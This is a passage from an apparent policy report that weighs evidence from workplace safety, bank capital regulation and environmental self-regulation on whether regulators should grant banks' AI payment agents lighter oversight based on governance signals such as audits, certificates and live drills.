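OSHA proved much better at admitting sites than at removing them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, examined the programme in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). Workers had died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008, and GAO found no record in the programme's files on those sites that its staff had responded. At some of the sites, OSHA's own inspectors had found violations related to the deaths, including seven serious ones at a single site. Some sites stayed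 in the programme even though they no longer met its definition of an exemplary workplace.

Deaths at thirty sites do not prove that members were more dangerous than other workplaces, since the programme had about 2,000 sites by then and included large industrial plants. The more serious failure was that OSHA did not reliably reconsider a site's status even after a death. Its inspectors had the information, but the people who ran the programme didn't act on it, and the national office had no system for checking on them.

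OSHA did not know whether the programme reduced injuries. It had paid a consulting firm to find out, but GAO judged the study unreliable because of its flawed design and low response rates, and OSHA had no plans for another. Members' low injury rates could not show that the programme worked, because a site needed low rates to join.

OSHA's acting head responded to the audit in August 2009 with a memorandum to the agency's regional administrators. *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009) set out changes they had to make in how they ran the programme.

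The VPP is still running. In June 2026 OSHA aligned the VPP's requirements with the seven elements of its general advice to employers on safety programmes, such as worker participation and regular evaluation. The association of member sites supports the change, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026). EHS Today's *OSHA Realigns VPP Core Elements* (2026) reports that the association will keep mentoring sites.

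OSHA has also created an easier starting point. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Debuts Safety Champions Program for Employers* (2026) describes a three-step guide to building a safety programme and reports advice that employers weigh the benefits of joining against the risk of enforcement. Employers apparently still fear that working with the regulator to find problems could lead to penalties.

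### The Cooperative Compliance Program

The VPP rewards sites that are already safe. In 1997 OSHA tried to make a similar bargain with dangerous ones. It wrote to about 12,500 workplaces with high injury rates to say they were on its priority list for inspection. A workplace could cut its chance of inspection by 70% to 90% if it joined the new Cooperative Compliance Program. To join, it had to set up a comprehensive safety programme that went beyond what the law required.

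The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, sued. OSHA argued that the scheme was voluntary and merely helped it decide where to send inspectors. In April 1999 a federal appeals court struck the scheme down. Because an employer that refused to take part could expect an inspection, the court thought that OSHA was in effect imposing a new safety standard. The law required OSHA to publish such a standard in draft and invite comments before adopting it.

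The ruling required OSHA to follow the procedure for making rules, but it did not forbid a regulator from offering fewer inspections in exchange for better management. A regulator that offers latitude to AI deployers could face the same objection, at least in the United States. If no bank can compete unless it has permission to run agents without approval, the conditions for getting that permission start to look like compulsory rules.

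The scheme offered lighter inspection to employers with bad records if they committed to improve, whereas the proposal would base latitude on governance that deployers had already demonstrated.

### What inspections prevent

Lighter supervision does no harm if inspections don't improve safety. The effect of inspections is hard to measure because regulators tend to inspect dangerous workplaces, so a simple comparison can make inspections look harmful. California's regulator, however, had chosen some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't.

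Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injury claims afterwards, and the cost of their claims was 26% lower. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or drove firms out of business. Because the regulator chose the workplaces at random, the difference can't be due to inspected workplaces having keener managers, as it might be if certified workplaces had fewer injuries than others.

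*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America and also found a lower risk of injuries in inspected workplaces. The risk was 25% lower, with a plausible range of 3% to 43%. Most of the studies it reviewed were not randomised, so the Californian figure is probably a better estimate of the effect.

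After the court struck down the Cooperative Compliance Program, OSHA began targeting workplaces with high injury rates directly. It had more candidates than it could visit, so it chose some of them at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied the results in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) and found that, on average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, or about 9%. They then used machine learning to predict where inspections would have prevented the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting those workplaces.

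These findings show that inspections work, but they also strengthen the case for lighter inspection of safe sites. Suppose a site would have half as many injuries as the workplaces in the study if it were not inspected, and an inspection would also prevent 9% of them. Exempting that site would lead to about 1.2 more serious injuries over five years, but sending the inspector to one of the best targets instead would prevent about five.

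The calculation works only if the regulator knows which sites are safe and sends the inspectors elsewhere. Running a programme like the VPP also takes up staff who could be inspecting dangerous workplaces. The 9% figure covers only the inspected workplace. Other firms may take care because they might be inspected next, and a firm with a long exemption has less reason to.

### Doing without injury counts

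The second premise holds up moderately well in workplace safety. Firms that voluntarily get certified seem to have roughly 10 to 20 per cent fewer reported injuries than they would have had without certification. The reduction is smaller or absent among very small firms and in some industries, and a written programme alone has no measurable effect.

Research on pollution supports a similarly modest view. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that these strategies can help but are not reliable enough to be the main way of protecting the environment. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, find that some of the clearest successes of voluntary programmes and other alternatives came when regulators combined them with traditional rules and enforcement.

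Researchers could reach these conclusions because they had injury counts. American employers in most dangerous industries must keep a log of injuries, and insurers keep records of the claims they pay. Hours worked give a common measure of exposure, so a regulator can compare a plant of 50 people with one of 5,000. OSHA uses the figures to decide who may join the VPP and where to send inspectors. Researchers used them to check whether audits identified safe firms and whether certificates and inspections reduced injuries. The counts have faults, as Alberta's modified duties show, and employers may leave injuries out, but comparing two sets of figures can reveal problems that would be missed with only one.

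Regulators of AI agents have no measure comparable to workplace injury rates. An injured worker usually knows about the injury, but a bank may never learn that its agent paid the wrong supplier, especially if it does little monitoring. A bank that starts to monitor properly will therefore report more errors than a careless rival and look worse. There is also no agreed measure of exposure. Errors per payment would make sense for an agent that pays invoices but not for one that negotiates loans. When financial regulators let banks assess their own risks, they could compare those assessments with actual losses, but in some areas losses were too rare to be much of a check.

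A regulator could begin to fill the gap by requiring all banks with payment agents to count wrong payments in the same way, and by testing samples of payments itself to find errors the banks miss. After a few years it could check whether banks with better governance had fewer errors, as McLeod's team did with construction firms. Until then, it would have to grant latitude based on assessments that no one had compared with results. It would also find it harder to spot firms that had learned to pass an audit without changing how they worked.

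Counts of common accidents are also a poor guide to rare disasters. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel under the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refining processes were safe. But slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a refinery can reduce falls while neglecting the risk of an explosion. Similarly, a bank could nearly eliminate duplicate payments by its AI agent without becoming any less likely to join a run on another bank.

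## Letting firms judge their own risks: the evidence from finance

Bank regulation provides the closest large trial of the proposal, and loan default records show how well it worked. Under the Basel II agreement, which Germany applied from 2007, a bank could use its own models to calculate its required capital if its supervisor approved its risk management. The bank usually had to hold less capital than before.

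Capital is the money that a bank's shareholders have at stake. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything, so regulators set a minimum. Shareholders often want the bank to borrow more, because borrowing magnifies their returns in good years, so permission to hold less capital is a valuable form of latitude.

### How Basel II worked

The first Basel agreement, which bank supervisors from the major economies reached in 1988, was crude. A loan to almost any company required capital of 8% of its value, however safe the company was. Banks had a reason to avoid their safest corporate borrowers, who paid low interest but tied up as much capital as anyone else. Basel II kept a similar method, the standard approach, for banks that wanted it. The alternative worked like this:

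1. The bank builds a system for rating its borrowers and uses it in its own lending decisions. In Germany it had to do so for at least three years.
2. The supervisor examines the model and the bank's risk management, and withholds approval until it is satisfied that the estimates are reliable.
3. The bank estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. In the advanced version it also estimates how much it would lose.
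4. A fixed formula turns the estimates into a risk weight, which is 100% for an ordinary company loan under the standard approach.
5. The bank holds capital of at least 8% of the loan multiplied by the risk weight.
6. Every year the bank compares its estimates with actual defaults and corrects the model if they disagree.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, point out that the designers set the formula so that banks would need less capital under their own models, to encourage them to build better risk management. Lower capital at approved banks therefore isn't by itself a sign that anyone cheated.

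### One loan

Suppose a bank lends £10m to a large company for two and a half years and honestly estimates a 1% chance that the company will default within a year. In the simpler version of the approach, the regulator supplies the other inputs, including an assumed loss of 45% of the loan if the company defaults.

The formula first converts the 1% into the default rate for a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years, which for this loan is 14%. It then subtracts the original 1%, which the bank should be able to cover from ordinary income. Multiplying the remaining 13% by 45% gives a loss of 5.9% of the loan. An adjustment for the loan's length raises this to 7.4%, so the bank needs £739,000 of capital.

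The table shows the result for other estimates. Under the 1988 rules, every one of these loans would have needed £800,000.

| Estimated chance of default | Default rate in a very bad year | Risk weight | Capital for a £10m loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 30% | £237,000 |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 70% | £557,000 |
| 1% | 14.0% | 92% | £739,000 |
| 2.5% | 20.9% | 122% | £977,000 |
| 3% | 22.5% | 128% | £1,028,000 |
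| 5% | 28.4% | 150% | £1,199,000 |

If the bank lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.5%, it needs £182,000 less capital for the same loan. The capital that supported £10m of such loans now supports about £13.3m. The same half-point reduction for a riskier company, from 3% to 2.5%, frees only about £50,000, because the risk weight changes fastest among the safest borrowers.

Shading is also hard to catch. A bank with 200 of these loans should expect two defaults a year if the true chance is 1%, and one if it is 0.5%. Even if the true chance is 1%, in about two years out of five the bank will see at most one default, assuming that companies default independently. But companies tend to default together in recessions, so a low estimate can look right for years. A bank can also shade its estimate without lying, by picking whichever of several defensible models gives the lowest number.

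### Estimates before and after approval

Germany is a good place to test whether banks did this, because banks there moved to the new approach one group of loans at a time. Of the 1,603 banks that Behn and colleagues studied, only 45 applied to use their own models, but those 45 accounted for about half of the loans. For several years, each of the 45 had some loans approved for the new approach and others still waiting for approval. It estimated the chance of default for both, but only the estimates for approved loans could reduce the capital it had to hold.

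Default estimates that did not reduce the banks' capital requirements were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. Those that did reduce them were too low in every year from 2008 to 2012. On average, the banks' estimates were 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points lower for borrowers in the approved groups than for the others. Yet between 2.1% and 3.0% of the approved loans defaulted each year, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% of the rest.

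The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways. But banks generally started with the kinds of lending they knew best, which should have made the approved estimates more accurate. Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, one with approval for that type of loan and one without. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default. The estimates on approved loans were still 22% to 45% lower, depending on the comparison.

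The interest rates are the hardest evidence for the banks to explain. In the smaller set of loans for which Behn and colleagues could work out the rate, banks charged more on approved loans than on the others, even to the same company in the same year. The banks seem to have known about risk that they left out of their estimates to the supervisor. Weak competition for a certain type of loan could also lead a bank to charge more, but it would not explain why the underestimates were worst among the safest-looking borrowers, where underestimating risk saves the most capital.

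Results were worse where banks had more discretion. In the advanced version, where banks also estimated their losses, risk weights were lower than in the simpler version in four of the five years, but actual loss rates were higher in all five. The final article, *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022), also finds that banks with more to gain underreported risk to a greater extent.

This is a serious problem for the proposal because the entry test was good. It required three years of real use and a record of accurate predictions, which is much more than a policy document. The approved models appear to have met that standard until banks began to benefit from the estimates. A bank that wants its payment agent to act without approval could likewise report the agent's errors fully while the regulator is deciding, then look for them less thoroughly afterward.

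### Banks that are short of capital

If banks understate risk to reduce the capital they must hold, those with the least capital to spare should do it most. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested this on large loans that several banks make jointly to one borrower. American regulators collect each bank's risk estimate for the same loan at the same time. The data covered 15 very large banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013.

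One bank typically put the chance of default 25% below the median estimate for the same loan, and another put it 69% above. Banks with lower capital ratios gave lower estimates, by an average of 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of difference in the ratio. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point. Plosser and Santos calculate that cutting an estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% on a typical loan in their data lowers the risk weight from 90% to 75%.

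The pattern also appeared within individual banks over time, so a permanent tendency towards optimism at banks with little capital can't explain it. It was stronger for large loans and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates from weakly capitalised banks were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged.

The two studies of lending don't fit together perfectly. Behn and colleagues find the most shading among safe borrowers and say that shading saves banks the most there. Plosser and Santos find that weak banks shade more on risky borrowers, and say that a bank has to cut those estimates further to save the same amount. Both explanations use the same curve. The studies measure shading differently, so both results may be right, but each gives less support to a theory that could explain either pattern. The evidence from the timing of approval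 and from banks' own capital is more convincing.

Trading gives a cleaner test because the results arrive within days. Banks report a "value at risk" for the assets they trade, usually the loss they expect to exceed on one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if a bank's estimates are accurate, its losses should exceed the figure about 0.63 times a quarter on average, however much risk it takes.

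Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.09 breaches a quarter before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The overall average of 0.54 looks excellent, but it obscures the rise during the crisis. The measure overstated risk when little was at stake and understated it during the crisis.

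Surprise explains some of this. But when a bank's equity (broadly, its capital) fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, after allowing for shocks that hit every bank at once. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when a supervisor most needs accurate figures.

Regulators do punish repeated breaches. Banks with up to four breaches in the past year are in the green zone, those with five to nine are in the yellow, and those with ten or more are in the red. Banks outside the green zone face closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements. Begley and colleagues found that banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just inside the green one. They argue that a bank in the yellow zone has already incurred much of the penalty, so it has less reason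 to be careful. Breaches also tend to cluster, which may explain part of the gap. If their argument is right, though, a regulator that removes a firm's latitude in one large step may leave the firm with little more to lose.

### The case for the models

The old rule was also inaccurate, and banks could exploit that without cheating. It required £800,000 of capital whether a company had a 0.1% or a 5% chance of default. A model that understated every risk by a third would still distinguish between those two companies. Behn and colleagues found that banks using their own models expanded lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and that the increase went disproportionately to companies the banks rated as safe.

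Banks' risk estimates can also differ for legitimate reasons. A bank that is good at recovering money from failed companies should expect to lose less when one defaults. Banks may also reasonably disagree about how far back to look for evidence, and data that include a recession produce higher estimates. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the agreements, estimated that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from differences in what they owned. The rest could still move some banks' capital ratios by up to two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%.

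Banks' own figures kept understating risk after the crisis, during a recovery, even though supervisors checked them every year. This is a stronger criticism of the models than blaming them for the crisis itself. Germany had only just adopted Basel II when the crisis began, and big American commercial banks were not yet using it to set their capital.

The approach also favoured large banks, because small ones could not justify the cost of building and defending the models. Governance tiers for AI could have the same effect if only the biggest banks can afford to produce the evidence required.

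### Northern Rock

Besides judging banks' models, supervisors in Britain decided how closely to watch each bank. Northern Rock shows what happened when they decided to watch one less closely.

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender based in Newcastle, grew very fast by borrowing from financial markets. By the end of 2006, less than a quarter of its funding came from ordinary savers. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace the money. News that it needed emergency help from the Bank of England set off the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The *Fifth Report* of Parliament's Treasury Committee placed the main blame on the directors for a "reckless business model", but it also criticised the supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor.

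Eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel had given the bank the lightest supervision available. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* reports that the panel extended the time between major reviews from two years to three. Pollock's *FSA's many failings* (2008) reports that the supervisors who dealt with the bank had proposed two years. The FSA's own auditors couldn't fully establish how the panel had reached its decision, because staff had departed from standard practice in the months before the decision.

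Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reports that the auditors' review, which the FSA summarised in March 2008, also found that the FSA had held only eight supervisory meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007. The bank was also the only firm of its importance without a risk mitigation programme, the list of problems that the FSA expected a firm to fix.

Northern Rock had looked well governed. Its costs were low, it had met its targets for years, and its customers seemed unusually reliable, with mortgage arrears at about half the industry's average. Almost all of this evidence concerned whether borrowers would repay the bank, but the bank failed because markets stopped lending to it. Some of the evidence was also false. In 2010 the FSA fined two former executives over arrears figures that had left out about 1,900 loans.

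Basel II made matters slightly worse. In June 2007 the FSA approved the bank's models, which gave mortgages a much lower risk weight than the old rules had. The directors decided they had capital to spare and in July announced a 30% increase in the interim dividend. The run began seven weeks later. The FSA had granted the bank two kinds of latitude, lighter supervision and lower capital requirements, on much the same evidence, so one misjudgement affected both.

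### Bear Stearns

In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a voluntary programme for investment-bank groups that was even closer to the proposal. A group's trading firm could use its own models to calculate its capital if the parent company accepted SEC supervision of the whole group. The banks also had another reason to join, because new European rules would have restricted their business in Europe unless they had a group-level supervisor. Five groups without another main regulator joined, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers.

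To qualify, a group had to maintain and document an internal risk-control system. It also needed a capital ratio of at least 10% under the Basel rules and enough liquid assets to survive a year without unsecured borrowing. SEC staff were supposed to inspect the risk controls before approval. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that the SEC approved four of the five groups before completing the inspections.

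Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, within about a week of rumours that it was running out of cash. It had about $21bn of ready money at the start of the month and, by its own figures, met the programme's capital requirements throughout, including during that week. The requirements allowed for lenders refusing unsecured loans, but assumed they would still lend against safe government-backed bonds, which they refused to do.

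The SEC's staff had seen many warning signs at Bear Stearns. The firm's mortgage investments had grown beyond its internal limits, and it was slow to update its models as the housing market changed. Its risk managers were short-staffed, at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and worked so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt. Yet the Inspector General found no sign that staff had pressed the firm to raise more capital before March 2008. They behaved as though they had no mandate to do so while its capital ratio stayed above 10%, so the entry requirements in effect became a reason not to act on risks they didn't cover.

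The Inspector General did not try to determine what caused the collapse. It is also not clear that the programme led the firms to borrow more. Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for each dollar of capital, but the GAO later found that several of the five groups had been more heavily indebted in 1998, before the programme existed.

The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008. By then Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to takeovers, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to supervision by the Federal Reserve. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work", because firms that could leave at will did not take the SEC's authority seriously.

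That explanation is incomplete, because the FSA made a similar mistake with Northern Rock, even though it had full legal power over the bank and the bank could not opt out. Staff at both regulators failed mainly by not asking for changes, and more power would have helped only if they had wanted to use it. Both cases count against the fourth premise, that the regulator will withdraw latitude when it should.

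### Why reliance on firms failed

The FSA was proud of principles-based regulation, under which it set broad aims and let firms decide how to meet them. According to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, its board stood by this approach even after the review of Northern Rock and blamed the way staff had carried it out. A year later its chief executive, Hector Sants, said the approach does not work with people who have no principles.

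*Paradoxes and Failures* (2012), by the legal scholar Julia Black, examines principles-based regulation and meta-regulation together because both leave much of the work of regulating to the firm. One difficulty is that a firm designs its controls for its own purposes. A bank's risk managers try to protect the bank, and they have little reason to consider the damage its failure would do to everyone else. Even competent managers acting in good faith can therefore permit more risk than the public would want. In many banks, the risk managers also lacked the standing to stop a profitable line of business.

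Supervisors made the problem worse by sharing the industry's beliefs. They too thought that markets priced risk well and that selling mortgages on to investors had spread the danger safely. When a supervisor compared one bank with its rivals, it found that the bank was doing what everyone else did. Even an entirely independent supervisor can share an industry's beliefs, so this danger is separate from favouring the industry. It could easily arise with AI agents, because most banks buy from the same few developers and supervisors learn much of what they know from the banks.

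Black had earlier described a "trust paradox" in principles-based regulation. Such regulation is supposed to build trust between the regulator and firms, but it works only where they already trust each other. A firm has to believe that the regulator won't punish an honest interpretation of a vague principle, and the regulator has to believe that the firm is trying to meet the principle's aim. If the proposal's governance tiers rest on similarly broad standards, they will need the same trust, which will be weakest with new entrants and after accidents.

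She argues that the success of these methods depends heavily on the people and institutions using them, and that leaving decisions to firms requires more skill from supervisors, who have to challenge a firm's judgement instead of checking a list. The FSA had treated its approach as a reason to do less. She doesn't conclude that regulators should go back to detailed rules, many of which banks had obeyed while defeating their purpose.

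### Limits on what self-assessment can earn

After the crisis, regulators mostly let banks keep their own risk models but limited how much the models could reduce capital requirements. The most direct limit is the output floor, which keeps a bank's model-based total of risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the total under the standardized approach.

Suppose all of a bank's loans were like the £10m one above. The standard approach requires £800,000 for each, so the floor is £580,000. A bank that honestly estimates a 1% chance of default needs £739,000 and is unaffected. If it lowers the estimate to 0.5%, it saves £159,000, compared with £182,000 without the floor. Moderate understatement therefore still saves money, but going further gains nothing. An estimate of 0.1%, which would reduce the requirement to £237,000 without the floor, now leaves it at £580,000. The floor limits how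 far a bank can reduce its requirement by persuading a supervisor to accept too low an estimate, but it also treats some safe loans as riskier than they are.

The Basel Committee agreed the floor in 2017, and countries are still phasing it in. In the EU it started at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030. The UK plans to start at 60% in January 2027 and also reach 72.5% in 2030. The United States has gone further since the reforms of 2010, because a large bank there can't use its models to lower its requirement below the standard calculation, only to raise it.

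The leverage ratio ignores estimates of risk. It requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, or £300,000 for the £10m loan. In the UK the minimum for the largest banks is 3.25%, though their deposits at the central bank don't count as exposures. American regulators relaxed their version for the biggest banks from April 2026. The ratio is a fairly low backstop. With $33 of assets for each dollar of capital, Bear Stearns would have narrowly passed a crude 3% test.

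In a stress test, the regulator describes a severe recession, with figures for unemployment and house prices, and works out whether each bank would have enough capital left at the end. This stops banks from choosing the conditions under which they look safe. The Federal Reserve estimates the results with its own models, while the Bank of England also uses the banks' models. The Federal Reserve tests large banks every year, and the Bank of England has moved its main test to every second year, with one in 2025 and the next due in 2027. The tests still depend on the regulator choosing the right scenario. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 because interest rates had risen, but the Federal Reserve's main scenarios in the preceding years had assumed very low rates.

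All three limits would also work for AI agents, and none would depend on a bank reporting its agent's error rate honestly. A regulator could let the bank check fewer of its agent's payments if the bank's own tests show a low error rate, but still require it to check a minimum share however good the results are. A ceiling on the money an agent can move would serve as the leverage ratio, and the supervisor's forged invoices would serve as the stress test.

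The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, holds individual managers accountable instead. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, provided it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Before the financial crisis, an executive could usually say that a failure had been collective. The regime remains in force in 2026, although in July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators set out plans to halve its administrative burden on firms.

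The regime limits self-assessment by holding someone accountable for it, and one case is especially relevant to firms that buy AI from others. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a sister company had built and would run. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure the bank had checked them properly.

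## How governance signals are gamed

A regulator can't watch every payment agent at work, so it has to judge a bank by governance signals. It can rely too readily on the bank's assurances, as TSB's chief information officer relied too readily on a supplier's. The third premise, that a regulator can tell good governance from the appearance of it, fails if a poorly governed bank can supply the same signals as a well governed one.

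### When a signal separates firms

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when a signal carries information, using education as his example. Suppose employers can't tell which applicants are able, but able people find it easier to get a degree. The degree then identifies able applicants if the higher salary makes it worth getting for them but not for everyone else. This works even if students learn nothing useful.

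For a governance signal, the condition is:

cost to a well governed firm < value of the latitude < cost to a poorly governed firm

Suppose a certificate costs a bank with tested controls £50,000 a year, mostly in auditors' fees, and costs a bank with only a policy document £200,000, because it also has to hire consultants to write procedures and assemble evidence. If the latitude is worth £150,000 a year, only the first bank will get the certificate. If it is worth £500,000, both will, and the certificate will no longer distinguish them. A regulator that offers more latitude for the same certificate therefore makes the certificate less informative. This is a problem for the proposal, because dropping human approval could save a large bank a lot of money.

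Some signals are much harder for a poorly governed bank to supply than others:

| Signal | What a poorly governed bank has to do | Extra cost to it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Adapt a template and have the board sign it | Almost none |
| Certificate | Write procedures and collect evidence for an auditor | Moderate, or small if the auditor is lenient |
| Named executive | Find someone willing to take the blame | Depends on how often the regulator punishes executives |
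| Incident log | Record very little | Less than none, since a thin log is cheaper than a full one |
| Live drill | Have controls that work on the day | High, unless it knows what is coming |

An executive who knows that the controls are poor should want more pay to be accountable for them, or refuse the job. But a 1% yearly chance of a fine like the £81,620 one in the TSB case has an expected cost of about £816 a year, so it would add little to the salary an executive wants. The risk of a ban from the industry should matter more.

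Careful monitoring makes a bank's incident log longer, so a regulator that rewards short logs rewards banks for monitoring less carefully. A log is useful mainly if the regulator can check it against another source, such as complaints from suppliers.

The live drill comes closest to meeting Spence's condition. If a supervisor sends a bank forged invoices without warning, the cheapest way for the bank to pass is usually to have controls that catch them. The money it spends on passing then pays for useful controls, whereas a student might pay for a degree that teaches nothing.

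A signal that works today may stop working when the regulator starts to reward it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them to control people, which became known as Goodhart's law. At present, a bank that rehearses switching off its agent is probably worried about the agent. If rehearsals earned latitude, banks would hold more of them, and might schedule them for times when little could go wrong. German banks' default estimates became less reliable in a similar way once those estimates determined how much capital the banks needed. A regulator therefore can't choose good signals just by looking at what well-governed firms do now.

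### What a pass is worth

Audits also produce errors when nobody cheats. Suppose 1,000 deployers apply for latitude and 30% of them are well governed. An audit passes 90% of the well governed deployers and 40% of the others.

| | Well governed | Poorly governed | Share well governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Pass one audit | 270 | 280 | 49% |
| Pass a second, independent audit | 243 | 112 | 68% |

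After one audit, slightly more than half of the firms that pass are poorly governed, because so many firms were poorly governed to begin with. The audit is more useful for refusing latitude, since 420 of the 450 firms that fail (93%) are poorly governed.

The second audit helps only if its mistakes are unrelated to the first audit's. An auditor who reads the same documents will mostly be fooled by the same firms. If the second audit passes 98% of both the well-governed and the badly governed firms that passed the first, the share stays at 49%. A bank could collect several certificates from one set of paperwork. The regulator would learn more if one auditor read the records and another tried to get a forged invoice paid.

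The regulator also gains more from making the audit harder for poorly governed firms to pass than from passing every well governed one. If the audit passed only 10% of poorly governed firms, 79% of the firms that passed would be well governed. If it still passed 40% of poorly governed firms but passed every well governed one, that share would be only 52%.

The result also depends heavily on who applies. A badge of good governance may appeal most to firms with something to hide. If 15% of applicants were well governed, a firm that passed one audit would have a 28% chance of being well governed.

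### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry had this problem with its Responsible Care programme. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the programme in 1989, when public confidence was very low. A few years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

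The codes covered firms' practices but let each firm set its own targets for results. Using less office paper could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions reports that American law requires, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted by its size and type of production. Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme. Large and well-known firms, which had more to lose from the industry's bad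 name, were also more likely to belong.

Members did not clean up faster than other firms, and in some comparisons they were slower. The evidence that they were slower is weak, because it disappears in a stricter test that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Its progress sped up after 1990, but members' progress did not.

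King and Lenox suggest that the programme acted as a "smoke screen". Without it, companies would have responded to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences. Once all the members had adopted the same codes, the bad companies were harder to pick out. Membership also gave a company some protection, since after an accident it could argue that it had followed accepted practice. A single framework for AI governance could have the same effect if it led banks to submit nearly identical files.

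King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier in the pollution figures because they measured their emissions more carefully than other firms. That would weaken the finding that dirty firms joined, but it would not by itself explain why members failed to improve faster. Members might also have progressed more slowly if they had already made the easy reductions.

### When firms keep their promises

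Firms sometimes keep their promises to regulate themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when such commitments led to better compliance at American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

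An earlier paper by the same two researchers had similar results. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinised them less. But the evidence for these effects was strong only among facilities with clean records.

A promise to govern an AI agent well is therefore probably worth more from a bank with a clean record, so a regulator should consider the promise and the record together. Close surveillance is one of the conditions under which firms tend to keep their commitments, so the regulator also has a reason to reward a commitment with more autonomy for the agent instead of fewer inspections.

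### Who pays the auditor

Regulators often ask for an independent audit because they don't trust a firm to assess itself. But the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, who would like to be hired again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in Gujarat, an Indian state where heavily polluting plants had needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996.

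Some auditors in Gujarat were evidently not taking all the readings, even though the state's rules looked strict. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Under the rules, the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

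The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

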